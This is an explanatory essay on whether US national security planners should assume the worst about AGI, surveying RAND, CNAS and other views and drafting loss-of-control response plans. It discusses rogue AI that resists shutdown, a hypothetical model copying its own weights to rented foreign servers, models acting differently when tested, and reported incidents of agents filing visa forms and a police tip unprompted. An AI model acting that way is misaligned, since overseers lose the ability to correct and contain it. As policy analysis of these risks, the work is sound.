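# Assuming the worst about AGI in national security planning: the argument for worst-case preparation and its critics

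## What it means to plan for the worst about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. People in the field disagree about whether anyone will build one soon and how to recognise it. Worst-case planning for AGI means preparing a government for the most serious dangers such a system could create, including amateurs acquiring weapons of mass destruction, war between great powers, and AI that people can no longer control.

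In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in July, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote that national security leaders should be ready for AI to upset their plans within the decade. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite position that month. In November, Jon Lindsay dismissed talk of AGI as hype in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). The disagreement is partly about evidence and motives, but much of it is about what people mean by "AGI" and "assuming the worst".

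### AGI and the terms around it

Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gave a Senate subcommittee a fairly standard definition of AGI in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) says AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore a month later and tied the term more closely to jobs. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and infer that it could do most economically valuable remote work.

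Other authors set the bar for AGI much higher or much lower. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers on the race to AGI, published together as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors did not ask for a common definition, and the papers do not share one. The table compares four of them with Lindsay's essay.

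| Author | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | One system that exceeds human cognitive ability in all areas | Chance "approximately zero" for 2027, 2030 or 2041 |
| Kreps | Autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several cognitive domains | 15 to 30 years away |
| Mueller | Better or more efficient than humans at a broad range of complex tasks, and able to improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
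| Brundage | Almost any reasonable definition, for computer work only | By the end of 2027 |
| Fearon | Any machine capability for tasks that until recently only humans could do, or that humans cannot do | Partly here already |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from the different definitions in the middle one. Lindsay grants that AI will outdo people at many specific tasks, so Brundage's forecast could come true and Lindsay could still say that AGI had not arrived. Definitions do not explain all of the spread, because Kreps and Brundage have broadly similar machines in mind but differ by more than a decade about when to expect them.

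This vagueness is a practical problem for planners because a plan needs a trigger. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, deny that AGI is an actionable threshold, because they expect AI's effects to come from the technology spreading over a long period rather than from sudden breakthroughs.

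One way round the problem is to watch for particular capabilities. About 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they wanted definitions based on what a system can do, such as automating research and development or working autonomously for long periods. Officials can at least test for these capabilities, but it is hard to see how they would test whether a system is "generally smarter than humans", OpenAI's phrase for AGI.

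Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The political scientist James Fearon regards phrases like "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as placeholders, because nobody can describe something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. He would rather ask what such a system could not do.

Loss of control, under the Singapore definition, is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed published definitions for the AI safety group Apollo Research and found no agreement on how capable the AI must be or on whether people can recover. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would, on its face, count a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. The AI incidents of 2026 could therefore count as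 losses of control under the bill's wording but not under the Singapore definition.

Stix and colleagues sort the outcomes by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm, and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can end it, perhaps with enormous losses. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. An emergency plan would be useless after extinction, so governments can only try to prevent the strict kind, and their response plans are for the bounded kind.

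A rogue AI is a system that pursues ends its developers and users did not authorise and resists or evades correction. The term describes how a system behaves, whereas loss of control describes the position people are in, though writers often use the two interchangeably. A rogue system need not lead to loss of control, since engineers might catch it and switch it off within the hour. Stix and colleagues also allow for loss of control that begins with a malfunction in a system with no unauthorised aims.

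### Forecasts, contingency plans and strategies

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. Brundage's end of 2027 and Lindsay's "approximately zero" are both forecasts. A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what, and with what authority, if a given event occurs. A strategy is the main course a government follows today to achieve its aims, given everything it thinks might happen.

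In the video version of his testimony, Mitre said Washington should have plans ready for a loss of control and for a Chinese technological surprise. RAND has also been rehearsing such cases. In the exercises behind Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants face an invented crisis that also signals a coming transformation of the world, and someone plays the national security adviser. According to a companion RAND report, the setting is a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which has to recommend a response.

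*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that the country avoids disaster whichever course the technology takes. It does not propose winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

Congress has given all three jobs to one committee. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose duties range from forecasting AI development to planning for AGI, according to Lawfare. The committee is also supposed to shape the department's advanced AI strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. These are heavy duties for a group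 of senior officers and officials who are required to meet once a quarter.

Militaries write plans for many events they think improbable. Between the world wars, American officers kept a plan for war with the British Empire, though probably few of them expected to fight one. Militaries do this mostly because a plan takes only some staff work and can save time in a crisis. Without one, officials have to work out who may order what while the crisis is going on, and they may discover that nobody has the legal power they need. Washington and Moscow set up a nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them how dangerous a misunderstanding could be. Brundage uses the episode to argue for settling AI safety rules before a crisis makes it necessary.

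Planning for disaster also does not require a gloomy temperament. Sarah Kreps, who served in the US Air Force before becoming a professor at Cornell, has said that constantly gaming out worst cases in the military left her more optimistic about the future. She was speaking to the podcast host Zachary Karabell in The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*.

A contingency plan can rest on a very weak forecast. When an interviewer for RAND asked Mitre in 2025 for the most plausible course of AI over five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He added that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be large enough to justify thinking them through. Some sceptics are similarly uncertain. A second commentary from the Center for a New American Security, in The Dispatch (2025), urges humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible.

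Planning for AGI still depends on a weak forecast that it could happen, because officials have limited time and a plan for something impossible wastes it. If Lindsay is right that the chance is practically nil, his argument counts against even drawing up plans, at least for dangers that only AGI in his demanding sense could produce.

### Three readings of "assume the worst"

The mildest reading is preparing for the worst, which means developing plans, legal powers and capabilities for a severe outcome without assuming that it will happen. For example, officials might write and rehearse a plan for what the White House would do in the first day after a company reports losing control of a model. Chorev and Predd's title sounds more drastic, but they also wrote that policymakers should debate AI strategies "with humility and caution".

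A government can go further and give the severe outcome priority in its budget. For example, the Pentagon could protect American data centres and AI laboratories against missiles, hackers and saboteurs in case a rival tried to stop the United States from reaching AGI. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, points out that most of the cost of such defences comes upfront and that heavy security can slow the work it protects. Anyone who proposes these defences has to address how likely such an attack is, because the money would otherwise go to something else.

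No-regret measures, which are worth taking however AI develops, are an exception. The Capitol participants agreed on the value of such steps, and independent government testing of AI models is a fair candidate, since officials who buy AI need to know whether it works. But the label is easy to apply too broadly. The Federation of American Scientists also lists, among its policy options, a government-wide hub for advanced AI risk modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center. It is debatable whether the hub would be worth the money if AI progress stalled.

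Acting on the worst case is different, because a government chooses its main policy, such as a race, a halt or a threat of sabotage, as if the severe outcome were coming. Mitre discussed two examples in the same interview. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense if the main fear is that China will reach AGI first, but it might spur China to race as well. A moratorium until people are sure they can control the technology addresses the danger of rogue AI, but might let China or another country pull ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lindsay quotes, wants a halt to large new training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", because he thinks superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone if built under anything like present conditions. The case for policies on this scale depends mostly on the forecast, since a government that turns out to be wrong will already have borne the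 consequences.

Many disputes about AGI arise because people confuse these readings. A critic who takes "assume the worst" as a demand for a crash programme may reply that AGI is decades away, which is a good objection to a crash programme but a weak one to a request for a rehearsed plan. Advocates can make the opposite mistake by defending the plan, which is cheap and hard to oppose, and then treating agreement as support for a race or a moratorium. One reading can also lead to another. A sceptic can accept the need for a plan and still worry about where it leads, because an office that exists to prepare for a catastrophe has a reason to ask for more money, and its scenarios may influence how ministers see a rival.

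### Which outcomes count as the worst

Mitre told the senators about five problems, which reduce to four kinds of bad outcome:

- Rogue systems: an AGI gets out of its confined environment, acts across computer networks on aims its designers did not intend, and resists shutdown.
- Mass-casualty misuse: an AGI acts as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" and takes people without expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
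- A rival's decisive advantage: another country gains a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back, or simply puts AGI to use across its forces more effectively.
- War on the way to AGI: a government attacks because it believes that a competitor is about to pull ahead, whether or not the belief is true.

Specialists rank these dangers differently. Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country overpower a nuclear-armed one, worries more about terrorists with biological weapons, and says he has no considered view on rogue systems. Kreps sees the main danger in the years before AGI, when governments can misjudge their rivals' progress.

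A planner also has to decide how bad a worst case to assume. Fearon compares much of the discussion to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AGI could seize another country's nuclear command system, for example, that country can disconnect the system from outside networks. But suppose the AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. "Okay, not sure what could be done in that case," Fearon writes. He argues that if planners may imagine an AGI with any power at all, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary.

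Fearon therefore proposes some limits. An AGI cannot break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin toss that a general uses to choose a line of attack. It cannot turn a brilliant weapon design into a working army without factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He admits these limits are loose, but they leave planners with an opponent that some preparation might stop.

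## The argument for preparing for the worst

George W. Bush's administration planned to reduce America's commitments abroad, and the September 11 attacks ended that plan. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab uprisings pulled him back in. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd begin their *Foreign Affairs* article with these three presidents, and their argument has four steps:

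1. Events that leaders do not control often decide what those leaders have to work on.
2. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the three upheavals.
3. They mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces could take, so they had to rework their strategies in a hurry.
4. AI could cause even greater disruption, and could do so this decade or even during the current presidential term.

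Chorev and Predd conclude that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI.

### What the three surprises show

The three cases in which a surprise came support the claim that a strategy built around a president's own priorities may not last a full term. They are not enough to show how often planning helps. Estimating that would also require counting the dangers that officials prepared for but that never arrived, and the shocks that a plan handled so well that few people remember them.

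What officials could foresee also matters. In 2000 a well-informed American official knew that al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans, but not the date, the target or the method. Chorev, a former State Department planner, was more cautious in RAND's August 2026 interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. He said that events forced a rethink of nearly every national security strategy after the Cold War, and that "some" of those events could have been foreseeable.

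Ukraine is an awkward example because the Biden administration foresaw the invasion, yet the war still dominated its foreign policy. American intelligence agencies warned of the invasion for months, and White House officials were planning responses before it began. Preparation probably made the American response faster and better organised, but it did not preserve the strategy of concentrating on China. Chorev and Predd could accept this, since they ask for readiness to adapt and do not promise that planning will protect a president's agenda.

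Applying the argument from wars and revolutions to AI requires separate evidence. Chorev and Predd's signs of coming change include the race between American and Chinese companies, near-daily reports of breakthroughs, and fears about jobs and engineered pandemics. Most of these show what people expect from AI, and people have also had high expectations of technologies that disappointed them. In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, bases his argument on capabilities. He writes that general-purpose AI has improved steadily for a decade and faster in the last few years, and that the leading companies say they are aiming for human-level systems. If the trends continue, he thinks those companies will probably succeed across a broad range of cognitive skills. This is better evidence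 than headlines because a sceptic can check the trend, though the conclusion still depends on the trend continuing.

### What "assume" means in the headline

The article is much milder than its headline. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for policy trade-offs and geopolitical shifts, and to look for practical steps it can take now. They address people who expect little from AI as well as people who expect a great deal, which suggests they want the government to prepare rather than act as though disaster were on its way.

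According to the summary of his interview on The Trajectory, a podcast that covers AGI and US-China relations, Predd wants leaders to treat AGI as "technically credible but deeply uncertain" and to assume that it will be transformational if it arrives. This assumption is about the size of AGI's effects, so an official could make it and still think that AGI will probably not arrive while he is in office.

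Parts of the article go beyond contingency planning. Chorev and Predd want steps that would "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness" as well as reduce risk, which is a present-day policy that would have consequences whether or not a crisis comes. They also predict that some ideas that now look infeasible or unnecessary will look urgent and self-evident in hindsight. They are probably right, but anybody can say this in favour of any proposal, and nobody can yet tell which proposals it will be true of.

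### Five problems and one rule

In a RAND paper of February 2025, Mitre and Predd set out what a government should prepare for. When Mitre presented it to the Senate subcommittee, he began by asking what the government would do if a leading AI laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers, "at the touch of a button". The model could look for flaws in software on a scale that no country can manage today, and either repair or exploit them.

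The first problem Mitre describes is wonder weapons. His example, a "splendid first cyber strike", would only stop the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack. The victim would keep any nuclear submarines it had.

Systemic shifts, the second problem, would come more gradually. AGI might favour forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than having it first. A government that fears a systemic shift should therefore spend more on training its forces and changing how they buy equipment, while one that fears a wonder weapon wants its own laboratories to finish first.

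The third problem is dangerous weapons in the hands of non-experts. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he worries that progress in related fields is making the practical work easier, and that AI agents might do part of it, since they can carry out tasks as well as describe them.

The rogue systems in the fourth problem, which Mitre calls artificial entities, could resist their operators without malice or consciousness. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

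The fifth problem, instability on the way to AGI, could arise even if AGI is impossible, since a false belief about a rival could be enough to start a war. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast from September, David Frelinger warned of "self-induced fears" about what AGI would do. His co-author Karl Mueller said that people who see a winner-takes-all race neglect how to keep the race stable. Lindsay may be right that the chance of AGI is close to zero, but Washington would still have to plan for a Chinese leadership that disagreed with him.

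Mitre and Predd argue that a sensible strategy for the five problems should "not over-optimize for any one". Mitre has since stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. The choice between a race and a moratorium is the familiar example, but smaller measures can involve the same trade-off. Mitre wants military cyber operators to experiment with the most advanced models, which should help the armed forces adapt. It would also put those models on more networks, giving thieves more ways to steal them and a rogue system more ways to escape. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, some countries decline because they adopt AI too slowly, while people elsewhere gradually lose their role in decisions because their countries adopt too much of it.

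Some measures help with several problems at once. According to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), the U.S. and Chinese governments will both want to avoid an unwanted war, and neither can by itself manage the danger from terrorists with new weapons or from autonomous agents that set off a crisis. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, which is a small precedent for cooperation.

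The rule is good advice, but it doesn't help an official choose between two measures when the budget covers only one. Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging the National Defense Strategy. Senators could use it to notice that a strategy ignores rogue systems, but not to work out how much to spend on rogue systems and how much on keeping ahead of China.

### A cheap plan and an expensive disaster

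Planning for a severe AI incident costs a few salaries, while the incident itself could kill thousands of people. Mitre and Predd rely on this kind of imbalance when they accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility". They write that the opposite assumption risks leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Wrongly taking AGI seriously would waste some researchers' time, while wrongly dismissing it would leave officials to face AGI without having thought about it.

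A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. A plan is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of the event, *r* is the share of the damage that the plan would prevent, *L* is the total damage and *C* is the cost of the plan. Take some invented figures. A planning office costs $10 million a year, an incident would do $100 billion of damage, and the plan would prevent 1 per cent of it. The office would then save $1 billion if the incident happened, so it is worth having if the chance of an incident in any year is above 1 per cent. If the plan would prevent a tenth of the damage, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

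The quality of a plan for AGI matters as much as the chance of AGI, though people argue mostly about the chance. Planning a response to an event is worth nothing if nobody could do anything about it, however terrible it would be. Researchers at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI take this possibility seriously in *Planning and Preparedness*, where they ask which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

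The argument from unequal costs could also justify planning for almost any catastrophe somebody can imagine, since almost any would cost more than a plan. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will do. It lists worst-case planning, war games and science fiction among the tools of futurethink, and observes that futurists commonly stop reasoning in probabilities. The warning is fair, because although one plan is cheap, an official with a hundred possible catastrophes and no idea which are likelier cannot sensibly pick ten to plan for. Advocates therefore need some evidence that AGI belongs near the top of the list. Bengio's trend is such evidence, but the fact that nobody can rule AGI out is not.

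More serious preparation also has greater downsides. Drafting a law that lets the president shut down data centres in an emergency takes little staff time. But once the law was in force, a president could use it in response to a false alarm or against a company he disliked. The country would bear that risk every year, even if no rogue AI ever appeared. The argument that preparing needlessly does less harm than being unprepared is therefore very good for plans on paper, but weaker for new powers and permanent agencies.

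### Time to prepare and time to respond

RAND's researchers report finding across their work on preparedness that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) make a similar point about new technologies in general in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. They warn that once a technology is in circulation, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare properly for its effects.

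There are specific reasons to start preparing for AI early. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, as Chorev points out, but they do not control AI. Officials have to learn from private companies what the latest models can do, and hiring people who can understand the answer takes time. As of 2024, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risk. Theft is another reason to start early. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and once a thief has copied the file, ordering the company to shut the model down does not affect the copy. Diplomacy is also slow. RAND's researchers on China think that cooperation with Beijing will need a deliberate effort, starting with existing but underdeveloped channels.

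Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, is concerned with a more immediate deadline. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that AI can automate both the repair of software and attacks on it. Whoever automates this work first can fix its own systems before others attack them, or plant flaws in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. He called this advantage "significant but perishable", and complained that the national security establishment was content to be reactive and passive. In his view, delay does harm even if no catastrophe follows, because the chance to repair the software first is lost.

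If a government prepares early, though, the technology may change before anyone uses what the government has built. A law that defines dangerous models by the amount of computing power used to train them may miss a later model that needs much less. AI could also shorten preparation time. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay in the online newsletter AI Prospects, argues that advanced AI may let governments deploy defensive security and verification systems quickly, late in the process but before a crisis. On that view, the useful work now is analysis and building understanding with rivals, which requires no immediate change of policy. This approach depends on governments getting helpful AI before they get dangerous AI, and on someone recognizing when to act.

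A separate argument is that a crisis leaves no time to design a response. Even a government with all the tools it needs might be slow to decide. In RAND games about AI-related unrest and attacks, Predd and colleagues found that players struggled to identify the attacker and agree on a response in time to be useful. This finding is hard to weigh because RAND also wrote the scenarios and so decided how fast events would move.

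*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), a December commentary from the Center for a New American Security, makes a more extreme version of the argument from speed. An AGI could in theory modify its own algorithms and architecture, improve faster and faster, and might then become a superintelligence before people recognised what was happening. The commentary therefore calls for precautions against worst-case outcomes "before it is too late", and does not accept uncertainty about AGI as a reason to wait. It goes further than Chorev and Predd by raising the question of whether humanity should try to stop AI from becoming AGI at all.

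If a takeoff of that kind is possible, it is also a problem for contingency planners, because officials put a plan into effect when they learn that something has happened, and here they would learn too late. A government worried mainly about this case would focus on watching AI development closely and setting limits beforehand, and would put much less effort into rehearsing its response. It would divide its effort differently if it expected months of warning.

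The blogger Scott Alexander also thinks that events may move too fast for governments to react to them as they come up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he adds that officials need to know what they are aiming for before they can regulate or react, and that hardly anyone can describe what it would look like for AI to go well. His post introduces a year-by-year account of a good outcome by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This is a reasonable criticism of much worst-case planning, because a plan that covers only the emergency leaves out what the government should want afterward.

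### When the event does not fit the plan

The September 11 attacks also show how a plan can fail. American aviation and air-defence officials had a procedure for hijackings, but it was based on the assumptions that they could easily identify the hijacked aircraft, that they would have time to pass requests up the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not crash the plane on purpose. All three assumptions were wrong, and people had to improvise that morning.

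A plan for loss of control could fail in the same way. Its writers might assume that one American company runs the system in known data centres and will alert the US government if it loses control. The plan would be little use if the company did not notice the problem, the system had copied itself elsewhere, or a Chinese company had built it. It might even do harm if officials spent the first hours of the crisis following it.

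*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, claims that nobody can contain or manage AGI with conventional strategic or military frameworks, and predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. A piece from the Atlantic Council argues more modestly that analysts can work out how to deter an enemy and limit escalation in a war like the recent one around Iran, because such wars are familiar, but that they have no comparable playbook for AI.

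Chorev does not expect total disruption, which would leave little point in planning. People tend to argue that everything we know about the world will disappear overnight, he says, "and that's never the case". He is probably right, at least about the early stages of an emergency. Whatever an AI system was doing, officials would still need to reach the company, find out which agency was in charge and know what the law allowed. Preparing for these general needs is useful even if planners guess the details wrong, unlike a detailed script for one scenario.

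One remedy is to test a policy against several futures. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out eight possible worlds in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that confident policies rest on hidden assumptions about which future is coming, and that it is dangerous to bet everything on one. According to a summary from UDLAP, a Mexican university, they think policymakers should choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous ones. The worst case has a smaller role here than in Chorev and Predd's headline, because the base case still guides policy, though the policy must also hold up in the worst case. The method cannot help with a future that nobody thought to include, but it should expose a plan that works in only one world.

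### Planning without an agreed date

Mitre and Predd did not try to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. Mueller and Frelinger also avoid relying on a particular definition of AGI. Mueller said on the podcast that most of their argument applies to advanced AI whether it is a single general system or something else with similar abilities. Officials can therefore agree on a written plan for who calls whom even if they never agree on a forecast, which is useful in a field where Brundage and Kreps disagree by more than a decade.

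In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on aims. They think that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with the technology in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among rivals to make building one possible. Few people would object to either aim, but the hard disagreements return once someone has to give something up to achieve them.

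Dates matter more as preparation gets more expensive. If Kreps is right that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, a detailed plan written today will be out of date by then, because it will name companies that no longer exist and officials who have retired. If Brundage is right about the end of 2027, a programme that takes five years to build will arrive too late, and the government should concentrate on what it can finish in months. Chorev and Predd's case for urgency also depends on timing. They say that events could force themselves on decision-makers "this decade, if not during this presidential term", and their argument would be much weaker if that read "this century". They need only a rough judgement that the chance of this happening within a few years is too high to ignore, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of a particular year.

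Danzig avoids the problem by starting from what AI can already do. He considers it a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI when present systems are making important but uneven, or "spiky", advances. A researcher interviewed by the Hoover Institution similarly distinguished checking whether companies' products are safe from working out what "the worst people in the world" could do with frontier AI. Analysts can begin the second task with the models they have.

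Even some critics of AI alarm could support preparation on these terms. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to the idea that AI is about to act on motives of its own, but it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. It argues from experience that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that the remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping. That counts against building a large new apparatus for AGI. It also gives a government good reason to repair the software in its hospitals and power stations now, which would be worth doing even if Lindsay turned out to be right.

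## What a plan for loss of control contains and how much of it exists

Researchers have written much more about preventing a loss of control than about what to do after one. Three of the fullest attempts at a response plan have appeared since July 2025. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in how developers and governments would detect, escalate and contain an incident. The Apollo Research playbook by Stix and colleagues is mostly about limiting what an AI system can reach before anything goes wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins when a system is already outside human control, and covers containing it, removing the threat and recovering.

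An invented example helps show what is missing. An American company is testing an unreleased model. One night, without being told to, the model rents computers from two hosting firms in different foreign countries, copies its own weights to them and starts running there.

### Noticing that a copy exists

The developer would probably be the first to notice a loss of control. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few checks by independent evaluators. They also warn that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

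Companies can be slow to notice when a model misbehaves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. These incidents did little harm, and the State Department processed none of the applications. But a two-month delay would matter a great deal in the example, because the copies could use it to rent more computers.

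Later that month, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want companies to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, and they list the copying of model weights as a particular concern. A company that followed this advice would have a good chance of catching the transfer itself, without having to rely on a complaint from an outsider.

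Even an alert company would not know what the copies were doing. The hosting firms know which machines the model has rented, but to them it looks like any other paying customer. Somani and colleagues want governments to share more information and track computing resources. These measures would help here only if the host countries took part.

Someone also has to establish what happened, since a spy may have stolen the weights without the model's involvement. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page. This distinction is useful for keeping records, but investigators might need days to draw it. The answer affects the response because Washington can threaten the government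 behind a spy, an option it lacks with a rogue model.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that the response should work even if both go badly. He may be right about a catastrophe too large to miss. In the example, though, responders have to locate a server before they can switch it off.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

If the company notices within a day and calls Washington, officials must then decide whether they face a national emergency or a matter for the company's security team. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and the companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate such an incident.

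Most proposed thresholds are based on damage. Stix and colleagues separate a "deviation" from more serious loss of control by the economic loss at which the Department of Homeland Security treats an event as national. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which considers China's emergency-management system as a base for handling AI disasters, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This is consistent with the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53, so officials in both places already work with a similar threshold.

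On the first day, the only damage in the example is the cost of some server rental, but this is also when officials have their best chance of stopping the model easily. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread, and still depends on computers that people can identify. If officials wait for the damage to reach a threshold, they will probably miss this window. They could count expected damage toward the threshold instead, but that would require predicting what the model will do, which nobody knows on the first day.

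A trigger based on the kind of event would be faster. The agencies' definition counts a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, so it covers the example. But it also seems to cover the visa applications, and if the White House held an emergency meeting for every incident that minor, it would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf". A better trigger might be a working copy of an advanced model on computers that its developer does not control. That would cover the example but not the visa applications. It would also cover ordinary theft, which officials would want to hear about anyway.

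The October practices do not fill this gap, because the agencies wrote them for companies. The agencies advise companies to score incidents by severity and run drills, which should help a company decide when to call the government. Officials still need a rule for how to respond to such a call.

### Naming who leads

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treats loss of control as one of three scenarios. It borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. In those fields, some office already has the job of receiving the first report, but for AI several offices could claim that job.

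In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes who is responsible for what. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is designing a system for AI companies to report incidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the companies' safety pledge. NIST, the NSA and CISA have their own channels for incident reports, and the Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of new models.

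All of these people would have something to contribute in the example. Clayton's agencies might know about the hosting firms, and the Commerce Department might have tested the model. But the roles announced in October cover advice and reporting and do not settle who would run the response or who could overrule whom. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) raised a similar problem a year earlier, when it judged that the administration's AI Action Plan was an ambitious foundation for managing AI risks but left open questions about implementation and legal authority.

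Deciding this in advance matters more as the measures get harsher. Gruetzemacher wants each more severe step to need approval at a higher level, with the most severe reserved for the highest political authority. He also suggests that some protocol might have to take effect by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would allow a response even if an AI had cut the government's communications, but it could also cause a blackout if a false alarm coincided with an ordinary communications failure.

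### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher's main contribution is to separate two kinds of containment. If an AI system is working against its operators, he recommends escalation, in which people deliberately impose increasingly harsh measures and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If control is slipping because many systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which cut the connections automatically and are easy to reset. Similar safeguards already exist in stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and in nuclear reactors, which have emergency shutdown systems.

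He then sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | If an AI is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdown orders and separation of national networks |
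| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries |

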